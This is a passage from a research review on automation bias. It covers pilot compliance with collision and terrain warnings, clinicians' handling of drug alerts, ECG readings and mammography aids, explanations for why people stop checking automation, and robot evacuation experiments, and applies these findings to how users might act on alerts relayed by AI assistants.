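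In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information in their experiment did the most damage when it came as a command or when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. They suggest that status displays may be better unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The distinction would matter for relayed alerts, which can describe a status ("your account is compromised") or give a command ("you must act now").

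However, the difference between the two displays has not held up well. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, ran a follow-up with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the advantage of status displays did not reappear. The study's main comparison was between the half of the pilots who were told only how reliable the aid was overall and the half who saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The pilots with updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This result is more promising than the one about commands, which came from groups of nine.

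### When the rule is to obey

Pilots have no time to double-check some cockpit warnings. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision looks likely, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off. International standards call for the pilot to start responding within five seconds. In *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, the airline association IATA calls an immediate and correct response essential for the system to work.

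When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate to command one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each crew's safety then depends on the other obeying the system. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying mostly children and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The only controller at work in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's system commanded a climb, and the cargo jet's commanded a descent. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction, while the cargo crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

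The automated command, not the controller's, was correct. The controller did not know what the two systems had commanded, and the Tupolev's crew had only seconds to choose between the conflicting commands. German investigators found that the rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about which to obey. The rules are now much clearer. Swiss pilots must follow the system immediately, even if air traffic control tells them otherwise, according to the country's aviation regulator (FOCA, *Resolution advisories*, 2025). OPSGROUP, a network for flight crews and operators, paraphrases the international rule as allowing one exception, when something more dangerous threatens, such as high ground or a stall.

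Pilots are meant to defer to these commands, and doing so isn't harmful deference, because no feasible check would expose a false command in time. They also need little evidence to justify obeying, since a needless climb usually does little harm and a collision can kill everyone on board.

### What crews do in the air

Real crews comply much less than the rule requires. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA*, analysed a year of radar data from busy European airspace, covering nine million flight hours. Eight seconds after a command, crews had followed it correctly in 38% of cases. The response was too weak in 24% and excessive in 4%, and the aircraft was moving the wrong way in 34%. Of the commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews had followed 55% by that point.

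The 38% figure understates pilots' compliance. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a revised edition of the analysis, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) calculate that an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Adding the standard five-second reaction time gives 8.1 seconds, so a pilot who responded correctly could still fail an eight-second test. Radar delays partly offset this, because a command may reach the ground up to three seconds after the pilot receives it. But slow reactions don't explain all the failures. According to FlightGlobal's report on the same research, correct responses to "climb" and "descend" commands never exceeded 30%, however long the command lasted.

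Other measures of compliance give very different results. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates Europe's air traffic, and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed*, pilots had not followed 15% of commands, and in 6% they had done the opposite. *TCAS RA Survey*, another account of that work, cites earlier estimates of non-compliance ranging from 1% to 35%. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of experimental runs, but complied on average for 96.6% of the time a command lasted. A pilot who responds one second late fails the first measure but scores almost perfectly on the second. A study of AI assistants will also have to choose how to count a user who ignores an alert at first but calls the bank a few hours later.

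Pilots follow false fire warnings in a simulator but fail to follow collision commands in the air, perhaps because they often have other information that conflicts with a collision command. In the EUROCONTROL survey, the main reason for not following a command, accounting for 45% of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft. Drozdowski and Michalski found that two-thirds of commands were to level off. The system often issues these when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards safe heights that a controller has already assigned. A crew that knows this has some reason to think the command is unnecessary.

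However, looking out of the window is a poor check if the crew has spotted the wrong aircraft or misjudged the path of the right one. In the revised analysis, Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft ended up further apart vertically when crews followed commands correctly than when they didn't. Airline pilots complied better than crews of cargo, business and military aircraft. Radar data can't show why crews disobeyed or which commands were needed, so it can't be used to assess the crews' judgement.

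There is less evidence on ground-proximity warnings, which alert pilots that they are too close to terrain. In the mid-2000s, FlightGlobal reported that the UK's aviation regulator had found seven false terrain warnings for every genuine one. So only one warning in eight was genuine, slightly below the 16% in the bank example. Under the threshold rule, pilots should still obey if missing a genuine warning is more than seven times as bad as pulling up unnecessarily, which it obviously is. The regulator worried that so many false alarms would slow pilots' reactions to a real one.

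When pilots react to a warning, they most often do so in about two seconds, measured by when the aircraft's nose begins to rise, according to figures from the manufacturer Honeywell that the Flight Safety Foundation published. The analysts had expected faster reactions to the most urgent warnings, such as "terrain, pull up", but response times were much the same for every type. Many of the recorded alerts may have come in clear daylight, when procedures did not require pilots to respond. The data don't show what share of warnings pilots follow or how many of the warnings they follow are false.

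### What carries over to AI assistants

Several of these experiments were small. With nine pilots in a group, one unusual pilot can move the average by as much as 11 percentage points, so small differences between displays are weak evidence. But the main effect is too large to dismiss because of small samples. In the student task, all but one of the participants with the aid followed at least one wrong directive, and participants in the second, larger experiment made nearly as many errors.

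Simulators may exaggerate deference, since mistakes in them kill no one and the students took part for course credit. Pilots also do much of their emergency training in simulators, where a fire warning normally means that the instructor has started a simulated fire. Someone reading an alert about their own savings has more reason to be careful and no joystick task to attend to, although other emails may distract them.

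On the other hand, a laboratory error rate could be too low, because warnings are rarer outside the laboratory. In the student task, the aid was faulty 12 times in little more than an hour, so participants had many chances to learn to distrust it. Drozdowski and Michalski's data contain one collision command per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. If an assistant raises a false alarm about a bank account only once or twice a year, its user may never get enough practice to recognise one.

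How often the alerts are right matters even more. The directives from the students' aid were right 94% of the time because real events were frequent. Break-ins are rare, so most alerts about them may be false. A user who responds to those alerts as the students did to their aid will act on many more false ones.

The action also differs. The students only had to press one button to follow a directive, and the pilots had a practised routine for shutting down an engine. Calling a bank takes an hour, and people tend to put off tedious tasks even when they believe the warning. Checking the warning is also less convenient, because the user has to open the bank's app, while the gauges in the experiments were on the same screen as the aid.

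People followed between 54% and 100% of the false directives and warnings in the student, checklist and engine-fire experiments. A reasonable first guess is that if an assistant that has usually been right relayed an urgent, plausible false alert, more than half of users would act on it without checking if that took a single tap. If acting took an hour on the phone, the share would probably be well under half, which is one reason a fraudster would rather supply a link.

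## Why do clinicians ignore most alerts but follow some wrong ones?

People in the cockpit experiments followed most of the false warnings they received, while hospital doctors dismiss most of the drug-safety warnings on their screens, including some that matter. But many doctors adopt a computer's mistake when it misreads a heart tracing or a mammogram, so they are not simply more sceptical than pilots.

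### How often doctors override drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription in an electronic record, software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If the software finds a conflict, it interrupts the doctor with an alert. The doctor can cancel the prescription or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway, usually after giving a reason, often from a list.

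*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of 80%, with no study reporting a rate below 55%.

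A high override rate can be reasonable. If four alerts in five require no action, a doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 80% of them. To find out whether doctors were right, many researchers had pharmacists or physicians review patients' charts afterwards and compare the overrides with guidelines. In the review by Poly and colleagues, these experts judged 63% to 100% of allergy-alert overrides appropriate, but 0% to 95% of drug-interaction overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly wide range for inappropriate overrides, from 3% to more than 90%.

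Two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed took place in intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. In one, doctors overrode about 87% of drug-interaction alerts, and experts judged none of those overrides appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode 92%, and experts judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Differences this large are unlikely to come from some hospitals having more careful doctors than others. Experts within a study usually agreed closely, so the two studies probably differed in the kinds of alerts they covered or in the standards the experts applied. An average of such figures would therefore mean very little.

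*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug-interaction alerts over three years in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers examined 496 of the overrides and judged 68% of them appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, doctors rightly dismissed about 41% of the alerts and wrongly dismissed about 19%. The 19% is a rough estimate because the reviewers sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

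Doctors can also override an alert without ignoring it. The most common reasons they gave included that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor might prescribe two interacting drugs but order extra blood tests because of the alert. But a doctor in a hurry may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest. O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that little could be learned about alert fatigue from answers such as "will monitor." Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed looked at what happened to patients.

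The reviewers in the Harvard study judged only the alerts that doctors overrode. If some of the 40% that doctors accepted were wrong, and patients missed out on a useful drug as a result, the study could not detect it. To count commission errors, researchers need to know when the computer is wrong, which is simplest if they plant the mistakes.

### Wrong readings of heart tracings

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, with a focus on healthcare, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. If clinicians working alone were wrong in 40% of cases, wrong advice would raise the figure to about 50%. Several individual experiments have found much larger effects.

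Some of these experiments used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print a computer's interpretation on the tracing, so the doctor may read a diagnosis before studying the tracing. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) asked residents, who are doctors still training in a specialty, to read tracings with and without this interpretation. Overall, it raised the share of findings they got right from 49% to 55%. But when the interpretation was wrong, residents made the same mistake 68% of the time if they could see it and 35% of the time if they could not. The printed interpretation therefore accounted for about half of these errors. The rest would have happened anyway, because tracings that a computer misreads are often hard for people to read too.

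A wrong interpretation can also change what doctors do without changing how they read the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a short case description and one ECG, and showed some of them a wrong computer interpretation. It had no effect on the residents' own readings, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart, 54% of those who had seen the computer's interpretation recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who had not. The computer's interpretation may have made them more confident in an opinion they already held.

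This result comes from a single tracing, but something similar could happen with AI assistants. Two users might be equally convinced by an alert, but only one might move their savings.

Doctors also accept wrong readings in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed up 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region whose ECGs had been read by a computer as showing one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The computer was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors (40%), and 12 patients received anti-clotting drugs they did not need. *Black Box Warning* cites another study, in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of wrong atrial fibrillation readings.

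Both rates are well below the 68% in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues. Practising doctors may have had more information, such as the patient's history and older tracings. But neither rate has a comparison group, so we don't know how many of these doctors would have made the same mistake without the computer.

Doctors also can't rely on feeling doubtful when a suggestion is wrong. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), wrong suggestions made ECG readings substantially less accurate, and readers' confidence had little to do with their accuracy.

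### An experiment with right and wrong drug alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment that comes closest to connecting the two patterns. The experiment used drug alerts, which doctors often override, and its participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical school. Each student prescribed for nine patients in a simulated system, working from a short history and a list of medicines for each patient. Every list contained one medicine dangerous for that patient.

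The system gave no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert.

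| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students followed 64% of the false alerts. They rarely left out a safe medicine when they had no alerts, so the false alerts caused most of these errors. They also followed about 92% of the correct alerts. These rates give a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.9, close to the values for the students with the faulty cockpit aid. The medical students could somewhat tell correct alerts from false ones, but they needed very little evidence to follow an alert.

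Students who overrode a false alert often pointed out that the drug reference listed no such problem, which suggests that they had checked it. Those who overrode a correct alert tended to mention the condition they were treating, or that the patient usually took the medicine. Practising doctors give similar reasons. These reasons may be sound, but a student could give them without checking anything.

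The students also prescribed the dangerous medicine far more often when the system failed to flag it (78%) than when there were no alerts (49%). Automation bias may not explain the whole difference, because when the system missed the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about another one. Students who had noticed that each list contained one problem might have dealt with the false alert and stopped looking.

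Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 59%, and faulty ones increased them by 87%. If all errors mattered equally, the alerts would have reduced errors overall as long as they were right for somewhat more than half of the patients. The cockpit aids had to be right about four times in five to achieve the same. The prescribing alerts could be less accurate mainly because the medical students missed so many dangerous prescriptions without help, whereas the students watching gauges missed almost nothing.

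These rates may not apply to experienced doctors. More than half of the students described their knowledge of medicines as only fair, few had any training in electronic prescribing, and no real patient was at risk.

### Mammograms with missing or wrong advice

Radiologists have years of practice at reading images, but they also do worse when an aid fails. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied an aid that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the aid's output, and 19 others judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the aid had got wrong.

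Readers without the aid detected 46% of the cancers that it had left unmarked, while readers with the aid detected only 21%. False marks had weaker effects, perhaps because readers can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, while a missing mark gives them no spot to examine.

The readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. This is sensible if an aid marks nearly all cancers, but it failed badly on a set of cases chosen for the aid's mistakes. The two groups were also in separate studies, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the readers.

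In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested advice about the whole image. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI, but the researchers had simulated the AI and decided which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

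| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Nobody graded the images without suggestions, so we don't know how many of those 12 mammograms the inexperienced radiologists would have graded correctly on their own. We therefore can't conclude that wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy by 60 percentage points. A wrong grade also isn't necessarily a missed cancer, since it may be one step too high or too low. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a signal of possible harm that needs further testing.

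The differences between the three groups are easier to interpret because all of them saw the same kinds of suggestions. Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. The more experienced groups seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than more distrustful of suggestions in general.

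A real aid that is usually right can do much more good than harm. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which nearly 106,000 women had either AI-supported breast screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading. It caught 81% of all cancers, compared with 74% under the standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The radiologists may well have followed some wrong suggestions, but the benefit outweighed any harm from this.

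### Experts who had already made an estimate

In the mammography experiments, readers saw the aid's output along with the image. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, instead had 28 pathology experts first estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with predictions from a working AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

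In 38 of the 560 aided decisions (7%), an expert who had been right the first time switched to the wrong side of the threshold, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the right one, again in agreement with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies reviewed by Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians gave up correct judgements for wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%.

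These rates are not comparable to the 64% of false drug alerts that medical students followed, because the 7% is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. It would be higher as a share of the cases in which the expert was right and the AI wrong. On the other hand, some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert who estimates 23% one week might easily estimate 27% two weeks later.

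The AI still made the experts more accurate on average, reducing their typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44, so the experts moved a long way towards the AI without abandoning their earlier views. The AI's weight was 0.48 when experts had ten seconds per image and 0.41 when they had no time limit. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

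### What separates the two patterns

Tsai and colleagues, Southern and Arnsten, and Lyell and colleagues compared clinicians who saw wrong advice with clinicians who did not. Together, their studies show that wrong advice causes errors clinicians would not otherwise make. It is harder to establish why doctors resist so many drug alerts, because none of these studies gave the same doctors the same advice in different forms.

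One likely reason is that a drug alert comes after the doctor has examined the patient, chosen a drug and entered the order, so obeying it means starting again. A printed ECG reading supplies a decision that the doctor has not made yet, so accepting it saves work.

Hospital records offer some support for this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about common painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts (845 of 1,412) when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not.

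This large difference doesn't prove that doctors were defending settled decisions, because they have good reason to continue a drug that a patient has already taken without trouble. The doctor's specialty may matter too. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the alerts, while doctors in family and internal medicine, who are more likely to know their patients, overrode 52%.

An interruption alone is not enough to make people resist an alert. The medical students' alerts also appeared after they had entered a prescription, and they still obeyed most of the false ones. They were working through a list that someone else had written, for a patient they had never met, so they had no reasons of their own for prescribing the medicine. Whether a person already has an opinion, and information to support it, may therefore matter more than when the alert appears.

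Doctors also have good reason to trust some advice more than others. The Swedish ECG software was right about 91% of the patients it flagged. In the Harvard practices, by the rough estimate above, at least 41% of the drug alerts needed no action, even after screening. Doctors who see many unnecessary alerts should require stronger evidence before acting on one, although *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that causes them to miss important alerts. Differences in accuracy could plausibly explain why clinicians follow some advice and ignore the rest, but none of these studies tested this by varying how often the advice was right. What people have heard about an aid may also matter. The medical students had heard that their alerts were highly accurate, but the alerts were faulty for half of the patients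 who had any.

Advice also differs in how hard it is to check. A doctor can often dismiss a drug alert from memory, knowing that the patient has taken both drugs for years. A radiologist who doubts a suggested grade may have little to compare it with except their own reading of the same image, which could be why experience helps so much. Yet the medical students followed most of the false alerts even though they could open the drug reference with one click. Lyell and colleagues also gave some patients longer histories and lists, and interrupted the students with a dose calculation in some of the other cases. Neither change significantly affected how often students followed false alerts. The longer lists barely increased the number of dangerous prescriptions that students missed without alerts, so they may not have made the task much harder.

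Accountability for mistakes is the explanation with the least evidence. Sánchez argues that an identified clinician is accountable for an unaided decision, while developers, hospitals and users share accountability for an aided one. Following advice might therefore feel safer than rejecting it. But doctors override drug alerts very often, even though doing so may leave a record. None of the experiments tested this explanation by changing who was accountable.

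Most relayed alerts resemble a printed ECG reading more than a drug alert, because the user usually has no opinion on the matter until the assistant supplies one. Users will therefore probably behave more like the residents and medical students who followed about two-thirds of the wrong advice they saw than like the doctors who override 80% of their alerts. But if an alert concerned a large payment that the user had made on purpose a minute earlier, the user would probably dismiss it at once, and would be right to, because they would know the payment was intentional and the assistant would not.

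## Why do people stop checking what automation tells them?

The medical students who followed false drug alerts could have checked them with one click, and the students in the cockpit task had accurate gauges in front of them. Researchers have proposed four main reasons why people don't check: they may want to save effort, believe that the machine knows better, feel that it shares responsibility for the decision, or have their attention on something else. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but the distinctions matter because a user who finds it too much trouble to open the bank's app needs a different remedy from one who opens it and still believes the assistant.

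### Saving effort

Psychologists have long described people as "cognitive misers", who put no more thought into a decision than they have to. Accepting an alert from a system that is usually right saves them the effort of looking into the matter. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx's *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Skitka and her co-workers took this view in 2000, arguing that automation bias comes from limits on how much people can process rather than from any particular belief in the authority of machines.

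People check less when checking takes more work, as in the labelling experiment with 2,784 participants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, summarises related findings that explanations reduce people's deference to an AI when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone, but can increase it in other conditions.

Saving effort can't fully explain this, though, because glancing at a gauge takes about a second. Skitka also found that students with the cockpit aid rated the task just as difficult as the other students did and reported trying just as hard, so if they were saving effort, they didn't notice it.

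Paying people to get the answer right doesn't solve the problem either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose obvious answers tend to be wrong and an AI that sometimes gave faulty advice. People got only about 31% of answers right when the advice was faulty, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Faulty advice still made people less accurate in the third experiment, where Shaw and Nave gave a reward and feedback for each puzzle. If people deferred to the AI only to save effort, the reward should have made them think harder.

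### Believing the machine knows better

The second explanation is that people trust a machine more than its performance warrants, because of its reputation or their own good experiences with it. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which participants could not check the machine's advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

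When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9. Those who rated the robot further above themselves were more likely to switch. The robot's appearance and manner mattered much less. People switched 68% of the time for a talking humanoid and 65% for a machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

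Participants had some reason to switch. They were unsure of their own answers, never learned whether the robot had been right, and could not know that its verdicts were random. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but also that its purpose was to process images.

The cockpit students are harder to explain this way, because they underestimated their aid's accuracy and knew that the gauges were always right. Skitka found that students who believed the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). But the aid did make students more accurate overall, so this belief was correct. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often followed fewer of its wrong directives. In the discussion, Skitka interprets this result the opposite way, but the table shows a negative correlation. We would expect that correlation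 if overtrust mattered, but also if students who checked the gauges caught more of the aid's faults.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pattern in this research that may reconcile the two explanations. Belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation when all the relevant information was easy to see. But when people had to look for the information, that belief mattered much less, and vigilance and effort mattered more. The belief is also far from universal, and some people avoid algorithms that outperform humans after seeing them make a mistake.

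### Sharing the responsibility

People often try less hard in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A person with an automated aid might treat it as another member of the team.

In the cockpit task, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong directives. The correlation was 0.66, higher than for any other attitude in the questionnaire. However, it comes from 39 students who answered after the flights, so they may have concluded that they had left the job to the aid because they had been following its directives.

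To test the effect of sharing the job with a person, Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs who were both responsible for monitoring the display. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. If sharing responsibility makes people careless, the pairs should have done worse, unless the second person caught what the first missed. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they may not have been watching closely. The evidence for shared responsibility as a cause is weaker than the evidence for the first two causes.

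### Attention and the loop that lowers it

The remaining explanation is that other tasks take up people's attention. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey put attention at the centre of a model that also includes the other causes. The example of a user whose assistant watches their bank account illustrates each step of the model.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model begins with the user's attitude to technology and the assistant's record. If the user thinks well of such systems and this one has been consistently right, they develop "complacency potential", a tendency to watch that assistant less closely.

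Circumstances then affect whether the tendency changes what the user does. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the model, these circumstances include workload, time limits, accountability and the design of the aid. Bias is stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. It is also stronger when the aid doesn't show a confidence level for each case.

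Next, the user's attention shifts away from other sources of information. They may stop opening the bank's app, or open it but take in little of what it shows, so they know less about the account than they think.

Skipping the check does no visible harm until the assistant misses a break-in or raises a false alert. On all other days, skipping it saves two minutes.

Those uneventful days feed back into the first step, because each one is a small piece of evidence that checking is unnecessary. The user's complacency potential grows, and they check even less. Break-ins that the assistant misses are rare, so this loop could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. Noticing a failure lowers the user's complacency potential, but a user who has stopped checking will notice fewer failures.

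The model explains why omission and commission errors occur together and why they can get worse in a system that works well. It is less useful for predicting how often they will occur, because it includes many influences but no estimate of how strong each one is.

The simple version of the attention account, in which people neglect checks because they are busy, has mixed support. Skitka found that students with the cockpit aid were not significantly better at keeping the moving target lined up, even though they needed less attention for the gauges. Lyell and colleagues made prescribing more demanding and saw no significant change in how often medical students followed false alerts. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart tracings. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's model, since attention can drift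 even when there is no other task, but that also makes the model harder to prove wrong.

### Do people overlook the evidence or dismiss it?

A student who followed a wrong directive from the cockpit aid might never have looked at the gauges, or might have seen that they contradicted the directive and believed the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Skitka tried to find out which was more common by giving people written scenarios that presented both sources of information, so that nobody could fail to look.

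In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. They heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. After confirming that they understood what each source recommended, the students made the decision 18 times. The computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was close or far away.

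Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The two were equally reliable overall, so someone with no preference would average zero. The students averaged 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, wherever the airport was, but one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

In that scenario, both sources recommended doing something. The other two scenarios tested whether people prefer acting to doing nothing. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home at night when either the computer or the gauges indicated that the engine was overheating and the other showed no problem. Another 61 imagined supervising a nuclear reactor in a similar situation. Again, neither group preferred the computer overall, with averages of −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor.

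People leaned towards whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, they followed the computer about 68% of the time when it called for a shutdown, and the gauges about 69% of the time when the gauges called for one. The lean was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, people leaned towards stopping the car in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

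Skitka treats this as a bias towards action, because people sometimes acted on the less reliable source. Under the threshold rule, though, their choice could have been reasonable. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If the two sources err independently and overheating was initially as likely as not, there is still a 31% chance that the reactor is overheating. Shutting it down is right if a missed overheating would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Real reactors overheat far less often than this assumes, but the scenario gave no base rate, so the students had little reason to ignore the alarm.

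People weighed the computer and the gauges fairly when they saw both, so Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had probably followed wrong directives without looking at the gauges. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since nobody recorded where the students were looking. The scenarios also gave exact reliability figures, which hardly anyone has for an AI assistant.

Some people dismiss evidence they have seen. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three people. The operators followed its classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which people chose bricks of different values with a robot's help. On the first move, participants could see a brick of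 the highest possible value, but the robot pointed to one hidden from them. In about 30% of cases, they chose the hidden brick. They may have trusted the robot too much or just been polite to it.

### Following a robot that had failed

The best-known case of people following a machine they had reason to doubt comes from a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 participants, one at a time, to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the robot entering the wrong room and circling twice before it reached the right one. A few minutes later, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway participants had come in through, and all 26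 followed it.

In follow-up tests with other volunteers, an experimenter told some people that the robot had broken down, but they still followed it in the fire. People began to question its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

The main result is weaker evidence of blind faith than it first appears, because the smoke was in the hallway participants had come through, so an exit in the other direction was a sensible choice. Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment also can't show whether the robot's earlier failure made people more hesitant. The dark room result is more troubling, since most people did not take a safe exit that was available. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of an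 emergency.

Later experiments in virtual buildings found much less deference. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports one in which a robot offered to lead people to an exit. It was followed by 75% of those who had seen no mistakes. This fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and less than 12% if both were true. When robots directed people from one robot to the next instead of leading them, no more than 27% followed the directions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot against the crowd.

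It is hard to say which results are closer to real emergencies. Wagner warns that people may not feel any danger in a simulation, and reports mixed results from attempts to confirm simulated findings with physical robots. He is also an author of the 2016 and 2020 studies and of the missile experiment, so confirmation from other laboratories would be valuable. A bank alert on a phone involves no smoke and usually no crowd, so the nearest comparison may be the virtual participants who saw only the robot. Most of them followed it even after a mistake.

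### What makes people check more or less

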